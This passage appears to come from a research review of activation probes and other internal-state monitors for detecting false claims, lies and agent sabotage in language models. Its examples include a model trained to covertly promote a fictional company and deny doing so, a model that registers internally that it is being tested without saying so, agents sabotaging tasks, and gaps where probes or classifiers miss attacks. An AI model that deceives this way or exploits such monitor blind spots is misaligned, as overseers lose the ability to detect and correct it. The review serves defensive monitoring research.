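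Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of depth, and compared several ways of combining them. The simplest averages one probe per layer and drops any layer that does little better than guessing on the training data. The most complex is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. On most of the larger models, the methods differed by less than 0.05 in AUROC. But on Kimi K3, the small transformer reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the average of linear probes. The transformer also took many more tokens as input, so its advantage may not come from how it combines layers.

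### Claims the model never worked out

If a model has not worked out whether a claim is true, a monitor cannot read the answer from any layer. When a model states the conclusion of a four-step argument without having followed the steps, a probe at every layer may perform at chance, and the average of 32 such probes will too. The model's failure to follow the steps then causes both the error and the monitor's failure to flag it. Such errors are likely to be common, since models answer few questions with four or more steps correctly unless they can write the steps down.

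Prompting the model to check a claim is one possible remedy. Tillman and Mossing describe "prompted probing", in which the monitor adds a description of its task and reads the state that follows. The prompt can direct the model to do a computation it is capable of, but it doesn't add layers. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before equations with three operations, a probe trained on such equations reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at layer 25. Having the model write out the calculation before the monitor reads its state should work better, though it uses extra tokens for every claim checked.

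Beliefs can be missing from the state in a similar way. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. When the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, their probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When the user was on the free tier, where the model behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that with free users the model may "believe" it has no such goal, in which case the denial isn't a lie and the probe should not flag it. An auditor using a free account would still miss the problem.

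### Monitors that developers already use

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a multi-stage system for monitoring the company's own AI agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, and human staff respond to the findings. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes inspect the model's state at every token it produces.

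Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also built systems in which a probe that takes little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic's probe reads all layers and covers both the user's message and the model's reply, while Google DeepMind's reads one middle layer and covers only the user's message. Anthropic's system held up well against attacks, whereas known attacks still got past Google DeepMind's more than 1% of the time. This doesn't show that reading all layers is better, because Anthropic was screening for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind for help with cyberattacks, which is harder to detect.

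False alarms matter less when a second stage checks the flagged answers. In the example with 100 lies among 100,000 answers, a language model would have to read about 1,080 flagged answers instead of all 100,000. But it would not receive the 20 lies that the probe missed, so the whole system misses any lie that the probe can't detect at its layer.

Another type of monitor translates internal states into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information, although the training does not require it to be accurate as English. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where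 the model's internal states represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The method does not require anyone to choose training claims or decide beforehand what to look for, but someone still has to choose which state to translate.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic wants more monitoring of internal states. Its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so monitors that read text may catch less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read internal states.

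All these systems look for misuse or misconduct, which is different from checking whether a claim is true. Misuse often has a distinctive vocabulary that a probe could detect within a few layers, so success at detecting it is weak evidence that a monitor could detect a false sum.

### Reading before or after the answer

Reading an early layer instead of a late one saves little time within a single forward pass. A model produces no token until the last layer has finished, so a monitor at layer 28 of 32 can still block the token. In a model that writes 50 tokens a second, a pass takes about 20 milliseconds, and reading layer 12 instead of layer 28 saves about 10. For a monitor that only raises alarms, that delay hardly matters, and the later layer reflects more of the computation.

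The early layer matters if the monitor also has to correct the answer in the same pass by changing the internal state. It has to read the state after the signal for whether the claim is true appears, and change it before the answer is fixed. There may be several layers between those two points for simple facts, but hardly any for sums, because their signal is still growing in the late layers.

The choice of token position involves a more serious trade-off. A monitor that reads the end of the prompt can act before the model has written anything, for example by having the model look up the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA by having the monitor predict whether the model's own answer would contain an error. Their average over layers reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81, depending on the model, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 on statements that were already complete in the prompt. The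 tasks differ in difficulty, but some loss is to be expected, because the model has not yet chosen its claim and the monitor can estimate only the risk of an error.

A method that scored the finished answers did much worse on the same questions, at 0.52 to 0.61. But the two methods differ, so the gap is only weak evidence about timing. A fair test would train the same kind of probe before, during and after the answer.

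When a model reasons in writing, a monitor can check its internal states before it finishes. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking* (2025) studies probes that predict an unsafe answer at this stage, which would let a system stop the model early. But the model may still notice and correct a mistake, so an early alarm can be wrong about the final answer even if it was right about the model's state at the time.

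Hollinsworth and colleagues read the model's internal states much later, by adding their question after each action an agent takes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotaging steps than a language model that read the transcript. But the question comes after the agent has issued its command, so the monitor can prevent the damage only if the system holds the command until the probe has scored it. This also delays every harmless action. The delay may be worth it for a file deletion or a bank transfer, but for a wrong date in a draft, an alarm after the sentence is finished is early enough.
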